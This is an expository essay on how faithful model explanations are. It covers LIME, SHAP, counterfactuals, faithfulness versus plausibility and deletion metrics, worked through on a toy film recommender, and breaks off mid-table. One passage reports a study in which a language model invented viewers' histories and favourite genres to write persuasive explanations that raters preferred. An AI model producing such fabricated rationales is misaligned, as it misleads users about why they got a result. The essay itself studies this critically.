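# Faithfulness of model explanations: inputs, effect directions, latent states and how they are tested

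## Model scores, rankings and the explanations attached to them

A predictive model takes facts about a case, called inputs, and returns a number, called a score. The score might be a loan applicant's probability of default or a film's predicted appeal to one viewer. Companies that act on scores often attach an explanation to the result, such as a reason for refusing the loan or a line of text under the recommended film. An explanation is faithful when the reasons it gives match the factors that produced the score.

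### From inputs to a ranking

A ranking lists options in order of score. The social network X has published the code that does this for its "For You" feed, and heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* describes the main steps. A neural network uses a user's history of likes, replies, blocks and mutes to predict how likely the user is to like each candidate post, reply to it, block its author, report it and so on. The program multiplies each probability by a weight, which is positive for likes and replies and negative for blocks and reports. It then adds up the products and shows posts with higher totals more prominently.

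X has kept the weights private, but made-up weights show how the score is calculated. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a block has a weight of −20. A post with a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a block scores 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. A post with a 15% chance of a like and no chance of a block scores 0.15, so it ranks higher. X ranks posts after scoring them, and according to the marketing news site PPC Land, a post's score does not depend on which other posts are in the same batch.

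Most models compute intermediate quantities between the inputs and the score, which researchers call latent states. Zhang and Chen (2018), in *Explainable Recommendation*, describe a family of recommenders that owe much of their success to these states. Such a model learns a list of numbers for every user and every item, and combines the lists to predict ratings. The predictions are good, but nobody assigned the numbers a meaning, so a given number in a user's list may not correspond to any taste we can name.

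Some latent states have names because engineers trained the model to produce them. *IntentRec* (Oh, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a Netflix recommender that first estimates what a member wants from the session: to continue a series or find something new, a film or a show, which genre, recent or old. It then feeds this estimate, as a vector, into the network that predicts the next title. The paper also mentions the wish for a short session as an intent of this kind. The system infers intent from what members have watched and when.

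### A recommender small enough to check by hand

A made-up recommender with four inputs has all of these parts. Each input is 1 if the statement is true of the viewer and 0 if it is false:

- x1: the viewer watches space films
- x2: the viewer watches slow dramas
- x3: it is late
- x4: the viewer's last session was cut short

From these the recommender computes one latent state and two scores:

- h = x3·x4, which stands for "wants something short"
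- score of film A = 2·x1 − x2 + 3·h
- score of film B = 2·x1 + 0.5

Because h is a product, it equals 1 when the hour is late and the last session was cut short, and 0 otherwise. A habit of watching slow dramas lowers film A's score and doesn't affect film B's. For a viewer with all four inputs at 1, film A scores 2 − 1 + 3 = 4 and film B scores 2.5, so the recommender ranks A first.

Anyone can work out by hand what this recommender did and check an explanation against it, which is not possible with the Netflix system.

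### The forms an explanation takes

The most detailed form of explanation in common use is the feature attribution, a list that gives each input a signed number for its contribution to the score. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates it with a model that predicts flu. Sneezing and a headache get positive numbers, the absence of fatigue gets a negative one, and a doctor can use the list to judge whether the prediction makes sense.

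Online services usually omit the numbers and name a few selected inputs. *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2022) examines a familiar version that shows users a row of items from their own history with a text like "You have interacted with those similar items before." Engineers like this form because they can add it to any recommender, since a user's history will always contain something similar by some measure. That is also a reason to be wary of it, because the measure may have nothing to do with how the recommender computed its score.

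A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different result. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and says it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. All other variables stay the same, and ideally the change is as small as possible. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest change is not always the most useful, because some things about an applicant cannot change, and they suggest offering several counterfactuals. This kind of explanation gives the applicant something to act on and lets the bank keep the model's internals private.

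Explanations can also be written as prose, which language models have made easy to produce. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) gave language models attribution tables and asked for a readable account. One table concerned a football team's chance of winning a "Man of the Match" award. The team's 2 goals, compared with an average of 1.3, had a contribution of +0.134, and its 8 attempts on goal, compared with an average of 12.3, had a contribution of −0.051. The resulting text reported the direction of both effects correctly. It also said that scoring is a key factor in how well a team does, which was not in the table. The researchers had asked for such remarks, but a reader can't easily tell which statements come from the table and which come from the language model's general knowledge.

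Other written explanations are tied much more loosely to the score. In *FIRE*, Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) criticise the common practice in recommendation research of training a text generator on customer reviews and presenting its output as the explanation. For hotels this yields lines like "the pool is nice", which reflect what guests thought of the pool, but the recommender may never have taken the pool into account. Their own system first computes an attribution, then passes only the most influential features to the language model. According to *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), language models can also write the explanation directly. If they do so without an attribution, other evidence is needed to show that the text is connected to the score at all.

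### Readable models and explanations after the fact

Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The film recommender is such a model, with formulas so short that anyone who has read them knows why film A scored 4. A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, comes after the output, from a method or second model added to the one that made the decision.

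Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should not settle for post-hoc explanation models, because these can match the original model's outputs while relying on different inputs. For example, a model might predict re-arrest from age and criminal history and never use race. In the data that Rudin worked with, both inputs correlate with race, so an explanation model could predict the original's outputs fairly well from race. The explanation "The model predicts this person will be arrested because they are black" would then fit the outputs but misdescribe the computation. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk tool widely used in US courts, when it fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

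Rudin proposes using a readable model from the start. The case is strong for predicting re-arrest, where a list of three rules about age and past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. But that evidence comes from tables of data whose columns already mean something. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but maintains that designers can build some readability into those networks too. Social media feeds have moved away from readable models. Heise online reports that X's engineers removed their hand-made features and now rely on a large neural network. Explanations of a system like that are mostly post-hoc, and two methods dominate.

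### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed. The idea behind it is that a complicated function may look roughly like a straight line if one stays close to a single case. The procedure needs no access to the model's internals:

1. Describe the case as a set of parts that can be on or off, such as the words of an email or the patches of an image.
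2. Switch off random selections of parts and ask the model for its score each time.
3. Weight each altered case by its closeness to the original. The usual weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ is a width that the user chooses.
4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted scores, using no more than a set number of parts, and present its coefficients as the explanation.

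For film A, querying all 16 on/off combinations of the four inputs and weighting them equally gives the best-fitting linear formula 2·x1 − x2 + 1.5·x3 + 1.5·x4 − 0.75. For the viewer with every input at 1, this formula gives 3.25, while the true score is 4. The fit can't be exact everywhere because no sum of separate terms reproduces the product x3·x4 for every combination. The result also depends on σ, which the user chooses. Giving nearby cases more weight, with σ = 1 and D² equal to the number of inputs switched off, raises the result to about 3.8 and the coefficients of x3 and x4 from 1.5 to about 2.2, even though the recommender is the same.

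Ribeiro and colleagues say that if a model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation of it. They recommend measuring how well the linear formula fits and reporting the result to the user. Even a rough linear explanation can be very useful, though. They applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME revealed a problem that could not be seen from the accuracy figure, which was that the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

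### SHAP and the Shapley calculation

Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number per input. They set three conditions for choosing these numbers. The constant and the numbers must add up to the model's score. An input that is missing from the case must get zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other inputs, that input's number must not fall. Only the Shapley values meet all three conditions. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants, and the method is named SHAP after him, for "Shapley additive explanations".

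To calculate it, one needs a baseline: reference values that take the place of an input while it counts as absent. Start with every input at its baseline value. Switch the inputs to their real values one at a time, in some order, and note how far each switch moves the score. Then repeat for every possible order and average. Written as a formula, with n inputs and v(S) for the score when only the inputs in the set S have their real values, the number for input i is

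φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

For film A, take a baseline of all zeros, at which the film scores 0. Four inputs have 24 possible orders. Here are two of them, with the average over all 24:

| Order of switching on | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Sum |
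|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3, x4 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| x4, x3, x2, x1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Average over all 24 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

Switching on x1 adds 2 to the score in every order, and switching on x2 subtracts 1, so their Shapley values are 2 and −1. Switching on x3 changes h from 0 to 1 and adds 3 to the score if x4 is already on; otherwise h stays at 0 and the score doesn't change. Since x4 comes before x3 in 12 of the 24 orders, the Shapley value of x3 is 12/24 × 3 = 1.5. The same reasoning gives 1.5 for x4.

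The formula gives the same result. The sets that contain x4 but not x3 are {x4}, {x1, x4}, {x2, x4} and {x1, x2, x4}, with weights of 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4. The weights add up to 1/2, and half of 3 is 1.5. The four values sum to 4, the difference between the viewer's score and the baseline score.

The result depends on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices, including all zeros, the population average and a sample from the training data. Its example is a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets half the credit. Against (1, 0), the second input gets all of it, because the first never changes. Similarly, if the baseline for film A is a viewer for whom it is already late, the credit for x3 drops from 1.5 to 0 and the credit for x4 rises to 3. Both answers for film A are valid.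 The first compares the viewer with someone for whom none of the four statements is true, and the second with someone else who is up late.

Attribution methods also disagree partly because there is more than one way to make an input absent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP without a fixed baseline, taking v(S) to be the model's average score over cases that share the known inputs. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found that this averaging can give credit to inputs the model ignores if they are correlated with inputs it uses. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten inputs it was given. Averaging gave non-zero values to the other seven, while a fixed baseline gave all seven exactly zero. The film calculation uses the fixed-baseline method, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley.

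Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for every subset of the inputs, or 2ⁿ scores for n inputs. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs, beyond which analysts estimate the values. Kernel SHAP, a popular estimator, uses LIME's regression with different weights. Lundberg and Lee derived these weights so that the fitted coefficients would be the Shapley values. With four inputs, a case with one or three inputs on gets a weight of 1/4, and a case with two on gets 1/8. The formula must match the model exactly when all inputs are off and when all are on. Fitting film A this way removes the constant of −0.75 and gives coefficients of 2, −1, 1.5 and 1.5.

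### Four reasons for recommending film A

Suppose the service now shows film A to the viewer whose inputs are all 1, and wants to print one short reason under the title. Four candidates are on the table:

- "You watch space films", which refers to x1.
- "You like slow dramas", which refers to x2.
- "You probably want something short", which refers to the latent state h.
- "It is popular", which refers to nothing in the recommender, since popularity is not one of its inputs.

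Any of these explanations could plausibly appear on a streaming site, and the viewer would have only the printed line to judge by, without seeing the inputs or the formulas.

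## What makes an explanation faithful

The four lines that the service might print under film A differ in how well they describe the recommender. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its stated rationale agrees with the model-supported factors. The stated rationale is the set of reasons the explanation gives, and the model-supported factors are the inputs and internal states that evidence about the model shows affected the output.

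Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define faithfulness similarly in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents a model's behaviour for a particular input, though they think this leaves much unspecified. Faithfulness matters legally in the United States, where a lender that refuses an applicant must send a notice with the "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues read the law as requiring reasons that reflect the actual basis of the model's decision.

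### Five things that agreement can mean

For film A the model-supported factors are the three terms of this viewer's score: space films (+2), slow dramas (−1) and the latent state h (+3). Someone who checks an explanation against these numbers could demand any of the following:

1. Every factor in the explanation affected the score.
2. The explanation leaves out no important factor.
3. Each factor moved the score in the direction that the explanation gives.
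4. The explanation puts the factors in the right order of importance.
5. Any internal state in the explanation is one that the model computed and used.

| Printed reason | Effect on film A's score | Did the factor affect the score? | Is the direction right? | Is it the largest factor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You watch space films" | +2 | yes | yes | no |
| "You like slow dramas" | −1 | yes | no | no |
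| "You probably want something short" | +3 | yes | yes | yes |
| "It is popular" | 0 | no | no | no |

The line about slow dramas meets the first demand because that habit did affect the result. Without it, the viewer's score for film A would have been 5 instead of 4. But people assume that a reason given under a recommendation counts in the film's favour, and this one counted against it.

The order of importance is less clear than the table suggests. Among the four inputs, watching space films has the highest Shapley value, 2, compared with 1.5 each for the late hour and the cut-short session. But those other two inputs combine into h, which contributed 3. "You watch space films" is therefore the main reason if one counts inputs, but the second if one counts internal states. Whether an explanation has to mention internal states at all is also disputed.

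One line can't meet the second demand here. A fuller explanation might tell the viewer that they probably want something short and watch space films, but that their taste for slow dramas counted against this film. Whether it needs to mention dramas depends on how large an effect has to be to count as important. A longer explanation omits less, but each added reason is another chance to cite something the model didn't use.

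### True statements and bad reasons

The explanation "It is popular" may well be true of Film A, but it is unfaithful because the score stays at 4 however many people watch the film. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) treats it as a separate failure when an explanation cites real features of an item that conflict with the user's established preferences. A recommendation's explanation therefore has to be checked against the item, the user and the model separately.

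Conversely, an explanation can be faithful but false. Suppose the recommender sets h to 1 because it is late and the last session was cut short, but that session ended because the phone rang, and the viewer would happily watch for three hours tonight. The explanation "You probably want something short" is then wrong about the viewer, but it is faithful because it names the factor that raised the score most.

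Explanations that faithfully report bad reasons are often the most useful. When LIME identified "Posting" as evidence of atheism, the explanation was valuable because it exposed a poor reason that the classifier relied on. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examined models with shortcuts, which are cues that predict the answer but are not the evidence the designers intended. Some training methods made the models' explanations more plausible, or the models more robust when the shortcut changed, without reliably making the explanations more faithful. One method improved robustness but reduced measured faithfulness. The paper adds that even a high faithfulness score would not show that a model uses the intended evidence.

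Faithfulness also doesn't depend on the prediction being correct. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model's explanation can accurately describe the reasoning that led to a wrong answer. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even if a scientific model predicts a phenomenon perfectly and an explanation describes the model perfectly, scientists can't conclude that the phenomenon works the way the model does. The model may reach the right outcomes by a different route, so they also need outside evidence, such as an experiment on the phenomenon itself.

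### What people find convincing

Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation. Two studies of film recommenders found that people can prefer explanations with little or no connection to the recommender's calculation.

In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) used a recommender that finds a path from a user to a film, for example from *Interstellar*, which the user had watched, through the genre "drama film" to *Dark Water*. A language model turned the recommendations into readable explanations, using prompts that contained different information, and 216 people rated the results on six five-point scales, including persuasiveness and transparency. Explanations written from the path alone had the lowest average rating, 3.12. Explanations written without the path or the user's history had the highest, 3.63.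 For these, the prompt specified only that the reader was a layperson and that the goal was transparency, so the model made up a viewing history or a favourite genre.

Length may explain some of that difference. The path-only explanations averaged about 28 words, and longer explanations tended to get higher ratings (a rank correlation of 0.46). The system had also picked the films for people other than the raters, so the raters had little chance of noticing an invented preference.

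Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, avoided the second problem by giving 326 people recommendations based on their own ratings. Their recommender describes each user as a mixture of five latent user types and predicts a rating by averaging the types' ratings in those proportions. One group read explanations based on the types, and another read explanations that compared the film with ones they had liked. The comparisons do not reflect how the model calculates a score, yet participants rated them as more transparent. The differences were small, and the test was a little unfair to the faithful, type-based explanations because the researchers had told the language model not to mention the weights of the user types. Those explanations were mostly general praise for "epic" stories and "deep" characters, which is less concrete than a comparison with a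 film the reader has seen.

### A rationale that is right by luck

Suppose the service shows "You watch space films" under every science-fiction title, using a rule unconnected to the recommender. The line happens to be right for film A and this viewer, because x1 added 2. But if an engineer removed x1 from the formula, the line would still appear.

By the definition above, the line is faithful on this occasion, but there is no reason to expect agreement next time. Researchers who study whether language models can report their own internal states call what is missing grounding. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) lists accuracy and grounding as separate criteria, and counts a report as grounded only if it causally depends on the state it describes. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) also requires a causal connection.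 *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) distinguishes claims a model makes about itself that "arise because they are true" from those that only happen to be true, and reserves the word "introspection" for reports that are both faithful and grounded.

One way to catch explanations that match a model by luck is to change the model and see whether the explanation changes too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) applies this test to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. It replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. For a simple model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, an explanation made of the gradients is the pair (w₁, w₂), so it has to change when the weights do. A map that looks the same after randomization can't depend on what the network learned.

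LIME and SHAP compute their numbers from the model's own scores. For example, if the coefficient of x1 in film A's formula drops from 2 to 0, the Shapley value of x1 drops to 0 as well. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) reports critics' claim that any match between a post-hoc explanation and the model's reasoning is a matter of chance. This claim seems too strong for LIME and SHAP.

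### Why human approval is no test

The most influential statement of the difference between faithfulness and plausibility is Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), an opinion paper about models that process language. They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they want human judgement kept out of its evaluation. They argue that people who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Likewise, anyone can judge the explanations for Film A, but only because anyone can read the formula.

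Researchers sometimes ask annotators to mark the words that justify a label, then score explanations by their overlap with the marked words. This rewards an explanation for citing the words the model should have used, even if the model used others. The method also fails for wrong predictions, which need explaining too.

Explanations can help people make better decisions without being faithful, so comparing people's decisions with and without them is not enough to test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and dismiss the silly ones. Their decisions improve because the highlights signal when the model is correct, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model used.

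Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, in front of a judge who has to weigh a prediction of re-arrest and believes that the explanation shows how the model reached it. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested how people respond to such explanations. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine vetting image classifiers for a company or regulator. There were three tasks:

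- Telling male from female monarch butterflies. The researchers taught the students how to do it but not the doctors, so the students were the experts.
- Telling monarchs from viceroys, a similar species. Both groups got the lesson.
- Telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Nobody got a lesson, and the doctors were the experts.

Each task had four images, and the researchers told participants that each image came from a different model with 97% accuracy. The researchers made up the explanations. They highlighted either the region an expert would look at or an irrelevant one, and added a faithfulness score that was either very low, such as 0.05, or very high, such as 0.95. Participants learned beforehand that the score was the share of slightly altered images on which a simple explanation model would give the same or nearly the same output as the classifier. They then chose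 one of five answers, from "reject the model" (−2) to "recommend the model" (+2).

The table gives the average change in that answer for the two tasks that had both experts and laypeople. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Change in the explanation | Butterfly sexes, laypeople | Butterfly sexes, experts | X-rays, laypeople | X-rays, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight moves to the right region, high faithfulness | −0.10 | 1.50* | 0.23 | 1.81* |
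| Highlight moves to the right region, low faithfulness | 0.25 | 1.05* | 0 | 1.11* |
| Faithfulness goes from low to high, right region | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Faithfulness goes from low to high, wrong region | 0.80* | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Doctors trusted a model 1.11 points more when the highlight fell on the correct part of the lung, even though they had seen a faithfulness score showing that the explanation was a poor guide to the model. One doctor wrote that the heat maps were "more important than any F value stats". The pattern was the same in the monarch and viceroy task, where everyone was an expert.

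Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is thin. Only one of the four relevant comparisons was significant, and it was not one of the two for X-rays. When the highlight was in the right place, the doctors responded more to the faithfulness score than the students did (0.82 against 0.32), though neither figure was significant after correction for 36 tests. The paper gives the corrected threshold as 0.0001, but its asterisks fit 0.05 divided by 36, which is about 0.0014. The sample was small, and the analysis kept only laypeople who had misclassified all four images and experts who had got all four right.

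Participants also saw a faithfulness score, so they didn't have to estimate faithfulness themselves. Patients and film viewers don't normally get such a score. Without it, laypeople in this study would have had almost no basis for judging faithfulness.

### The assumptions behind existing tests

If people can't judge faithfulness, researchers have to test it on the model. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three assumptions, which they describe but do not endorse.

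The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. It also implies that an explanation which is itself a model, such as a list of rules, is unfaithful if its decisions differ from the original model's. Counterexamples to the assumption are easy to find. With inputs of 0 and 1, x3·x4 always equals the smaller of x3 and x4, so a recommender that multiplies them and one that picks the smaller value make the same prediction for every viewer but compute it differently. Rudin gives a more worrying example of the same kind, in which an explanation model uses race to reproduce another model's re-arrest predictions.

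The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation therefore counts as unfaithful if it changes a lot between two nearly identical inputs with the same output. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this test is better for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, since one such pair is enough to show that a method is unfaithful, while a proof might require checking the whole input space. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the assumption suits language models, because removing a comma can change a model's answer. So two prompts that look alike to a person may not be similar inputs to the model.

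The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Tests rely on this assumption when they delete the supposedly important words and check whether the output changes. The assumption fails for Film A, where setting either x3 or x4 to 0 lowers the score from 4 to 1. If the two contributions were independent, setting both to 0 would lower the score by 6, but it lowers it by only 3.

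### Must post-hoc explanations be wrong?

Rudin has an argument that would make much of this testing unnecessary, because it concludes that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. An explanation of a black box is a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour.
2. If the explanation were completely faithful to what the black box computes, it would equal the black box.
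3. In that case people could use the explanation alone, and the original model would have been readable all along.
4. But the black box is too complicated for people to read.
5. So the explanation must differ from the black box somewhere, and it is wrong there.

Rudin argues that an explanation model that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't rely on the explanation in any case. Rudin would prefer to call such models "summaries of predictions".

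Step 4 doesn't hold for every system that Rudin calls a black box, since the term also covers models that are merely secret. If the film service hid its formula, an outsider could recover all of film A's scores with 16 queries. For large neural networks, step 4 is hard to deny, and the disagreement is about step 1. Many explanations are not meant to replace the model. "Watching slow dramas lowered this viewer's score by 1" is true of film A, though nobody could use it to run the recommender. The explanation is partial, because it leaves out the other factors, and local, because it concerns one viewer, but neither limit makes it wrong.

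This reply defends single statements better than it defends LIME, because LIME does build a replacement formula, which gives film A 3.25 instead of 4. Defenders of such approximations say that science is full of useful falsehoods. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare simplified models to a do-it-yourself kit that trained professionals can use to work out what would happen if an input changed and where the system might break. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that the readable models Rudin favours are themselves simplifications of the world. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because even a readable model that oversimplifies crime shows a defendant exactly how it produced the score, which an oversimplified explanation of a model can't do.

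Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, offers a better way to separate harmless falsehoods from harmful ones, applying a view of idealization on which a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the result. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles do not interact, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions make almost no difference. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution failed the test by assuming that deposits from roads spread only 5 km, which shifted blame from motorways to farms. LIME's formula for film A also fails, because it distorts the product x3·x4, which supplies 3 of the 4 points. Sullivan finds that leading attribution and counterfactual methods often fail too.

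Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations by their results, citing an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the system highlighted parts of the X-ray. This improvement is a good reason to show the highlights, but it isn't evidence that they are faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the punctuation marks shows.

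Jacovi and Goldberg argue that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that must be verified. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a network gives some words more weight than others. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg accept much of Rudin's premise. An explanation that simplifies a model loses information, so it will deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs. But they conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is and where, because if every method fails a strict test, publishing one more counterexample adds little. A method might be faithful enough for sentiment in film reviews but not for question answering, or in one region of the input space but not in another.

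Film A shows what the second kind of measurement could look like. The Shapley values for the viewer with all inputs at 1 correspond to the formula 2·x1 − x2 + 1.5·x3 + 1.5·x4. Across all 16 possible viewers, it gives the right score for the 8 whose x3 and x4 are equal and a score 1.5 too high for the other 8. The formula is unfaithful on a yes-or-no test but right half the time on a graded one. Rudin's reason for distrusting all of it no longer applies, because anyone can tell in advance which half is right. Nobody has a comparable account of where an explanation is right for a large neural network, and Jacovi and Goldberg left the design of graded measures as a challenge to the field.

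## Naming the inputs the model used

The line "You watch space films" implies that the recommender used that input to score film A. "Used" can mean that the input was necessary, so the score would have been different without it, or that it was sufficient, so it could produce most of the score on its own. An input can easily be one without being the other.

### From court cases to reruns of a model

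Both ideas come from the study of causes. Tian and Pearl define them for a possible cause x and an outcome y in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), a paper that first appeared in 2000:

- Probability of necessity: PN = P(y would not have happened without x, given that x and y both happened)
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(y would have happened with x, given that neither happened)

A worker who fell ill after handling a chemical and sues the employer needs a high probability of necessity (PN). An official deciding whether healthy people may be exposed to the chemical cares about the probability of sufficiency (PS).

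Statistics on who was exposed and who fell ill can't determine either number exactly, because nobody can observe the same worker both with and without the exposure. Tian and Pearl show that the data still limit the range of possible values. If no third factor influences both exposure and illness, PN is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the illness rate among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. A chemical that triples the rate therefore has a PN of at least 2/3. Courts have often asked for an RR above 2, which guarantees a PN above one half.

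With a model this obstacle disappears, since anyone who can query it can run the same case again with one input changed. For film A a single rerun gives a definite answer. Language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, submit each altered input three times and count:

- PN(f) = share of valid trials in which changing factor f changed the output
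- PS(f) = share of valid trials in which keeping f and removing the other factors left the output the same

This PS differs slightly from Tian and Pearl's original, which starts from a case without the cause and adds it. Pawar and colleagues start from the full case and remove everything except the cause, as most tests of explanations do.

*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) uses the sentence "I hate women" to show why one number per input is not enough. In a good hate speech classifier, the word "women" should have high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, and low sufficiency, because merely mentioning women is not hateful. A single importance score for "women" would not separate these two properties. When Balkır and colleagues compared hate speech classifiers, they found that necessity and sufficiency corresponded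 to different kinds of false positive. A classifier that treats the name of a group as sufficient is likely to flag "I love" followed by that name, while one that doesn't treat a target group as necessary is likely to flag angry text about something like cauliflower.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores

The standard formulas come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that process text. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its predicted answer for the text x, and let r be the rationale, meaning the words that an explanation picks out. Then:

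- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means removing the rationale lowered the probability of the model's prediction. For sufficiency, a low score is good because the formula measures how much that probability drops when the model is given only the rationale. A sufficiency score of 0 means the rationale alone gave the same probability as the whole text.

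Both formulas work on film A if its score replaces the probability and "removing" an input means setting it to 0. The viewer with all four inputs at 1 has a score of 4.

| Inputs named | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Score with only them | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 | 5 | −1 | −1 | 5 |
| x3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| x3 and x4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
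| x1, x3 and x4 | −1 | 5 | 5 | −1 |

The late hour, x3, is necessary but not sufficient. Removing it lowers the model's score by 3 points, but keeping only x3 lowers it by all 4, since a late hour has no effect unless the last session was also cut short. Comprehensiveness is 3 for both x3 alone and the pair {x3, x4}, so it doesn't show whether x4 belongs in the explanation. The sufficiency score does, because it improves from 4 to 1 when x4 is added. The taste for slow dramas, x2, has negative comprehensiveness because removing it raises the model's score.

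An explanation that names every input has a sufficiency of 0 for any model, so sufficiency scores are comparable only between explanations of similar length. When a method scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues keep the k highest-scoring words, where k is the average number of words that human annotators marked in that kind of text.

### Removing inputs in order

Any fixed length is somewhat arbitrary. A way around this is to remove inputs one after another, starting with the one that the explanation ranks highest, and watch the score fall. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, did this with image classifiers, replacing small squares of the picture with random pixels. The average drop is the area over the perturbation curve:

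AOPC = 1/(K + 1) · Σ [ m(x) − m(x without the top k parts) ], for k = 0 to K.

A high value is good. DeYoung and colleagues adapted the method by removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They averaged sufficiency over the same steps, and low sufficiency values are still good. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies language models with some attention layers removed, applies both scores to LIME and Kernel SHAP at 10% to 50% of the words.

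Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, plot the score itself and run the procedure in both directions. For the deletion curve, they start from the full image and blank out the most important pixels first. If the explanation is good, the probability drops sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For the insertion curve, they start from a blurred copy and restore the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) treats deletion as a test of necessity and insertion as a test of sufficiency.

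The table shows the score after each step for two rankings of film A's inputs, one that starts with x1, as the Shapley ranking does, and one that starts with x3. The area is estimated with the trapezoid rule, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1.

| Order | Start | 1 input | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 4 inputs | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete x1, x3, x4, x2 | 4 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
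| Delete x3, x1, x4, x2 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.25 |
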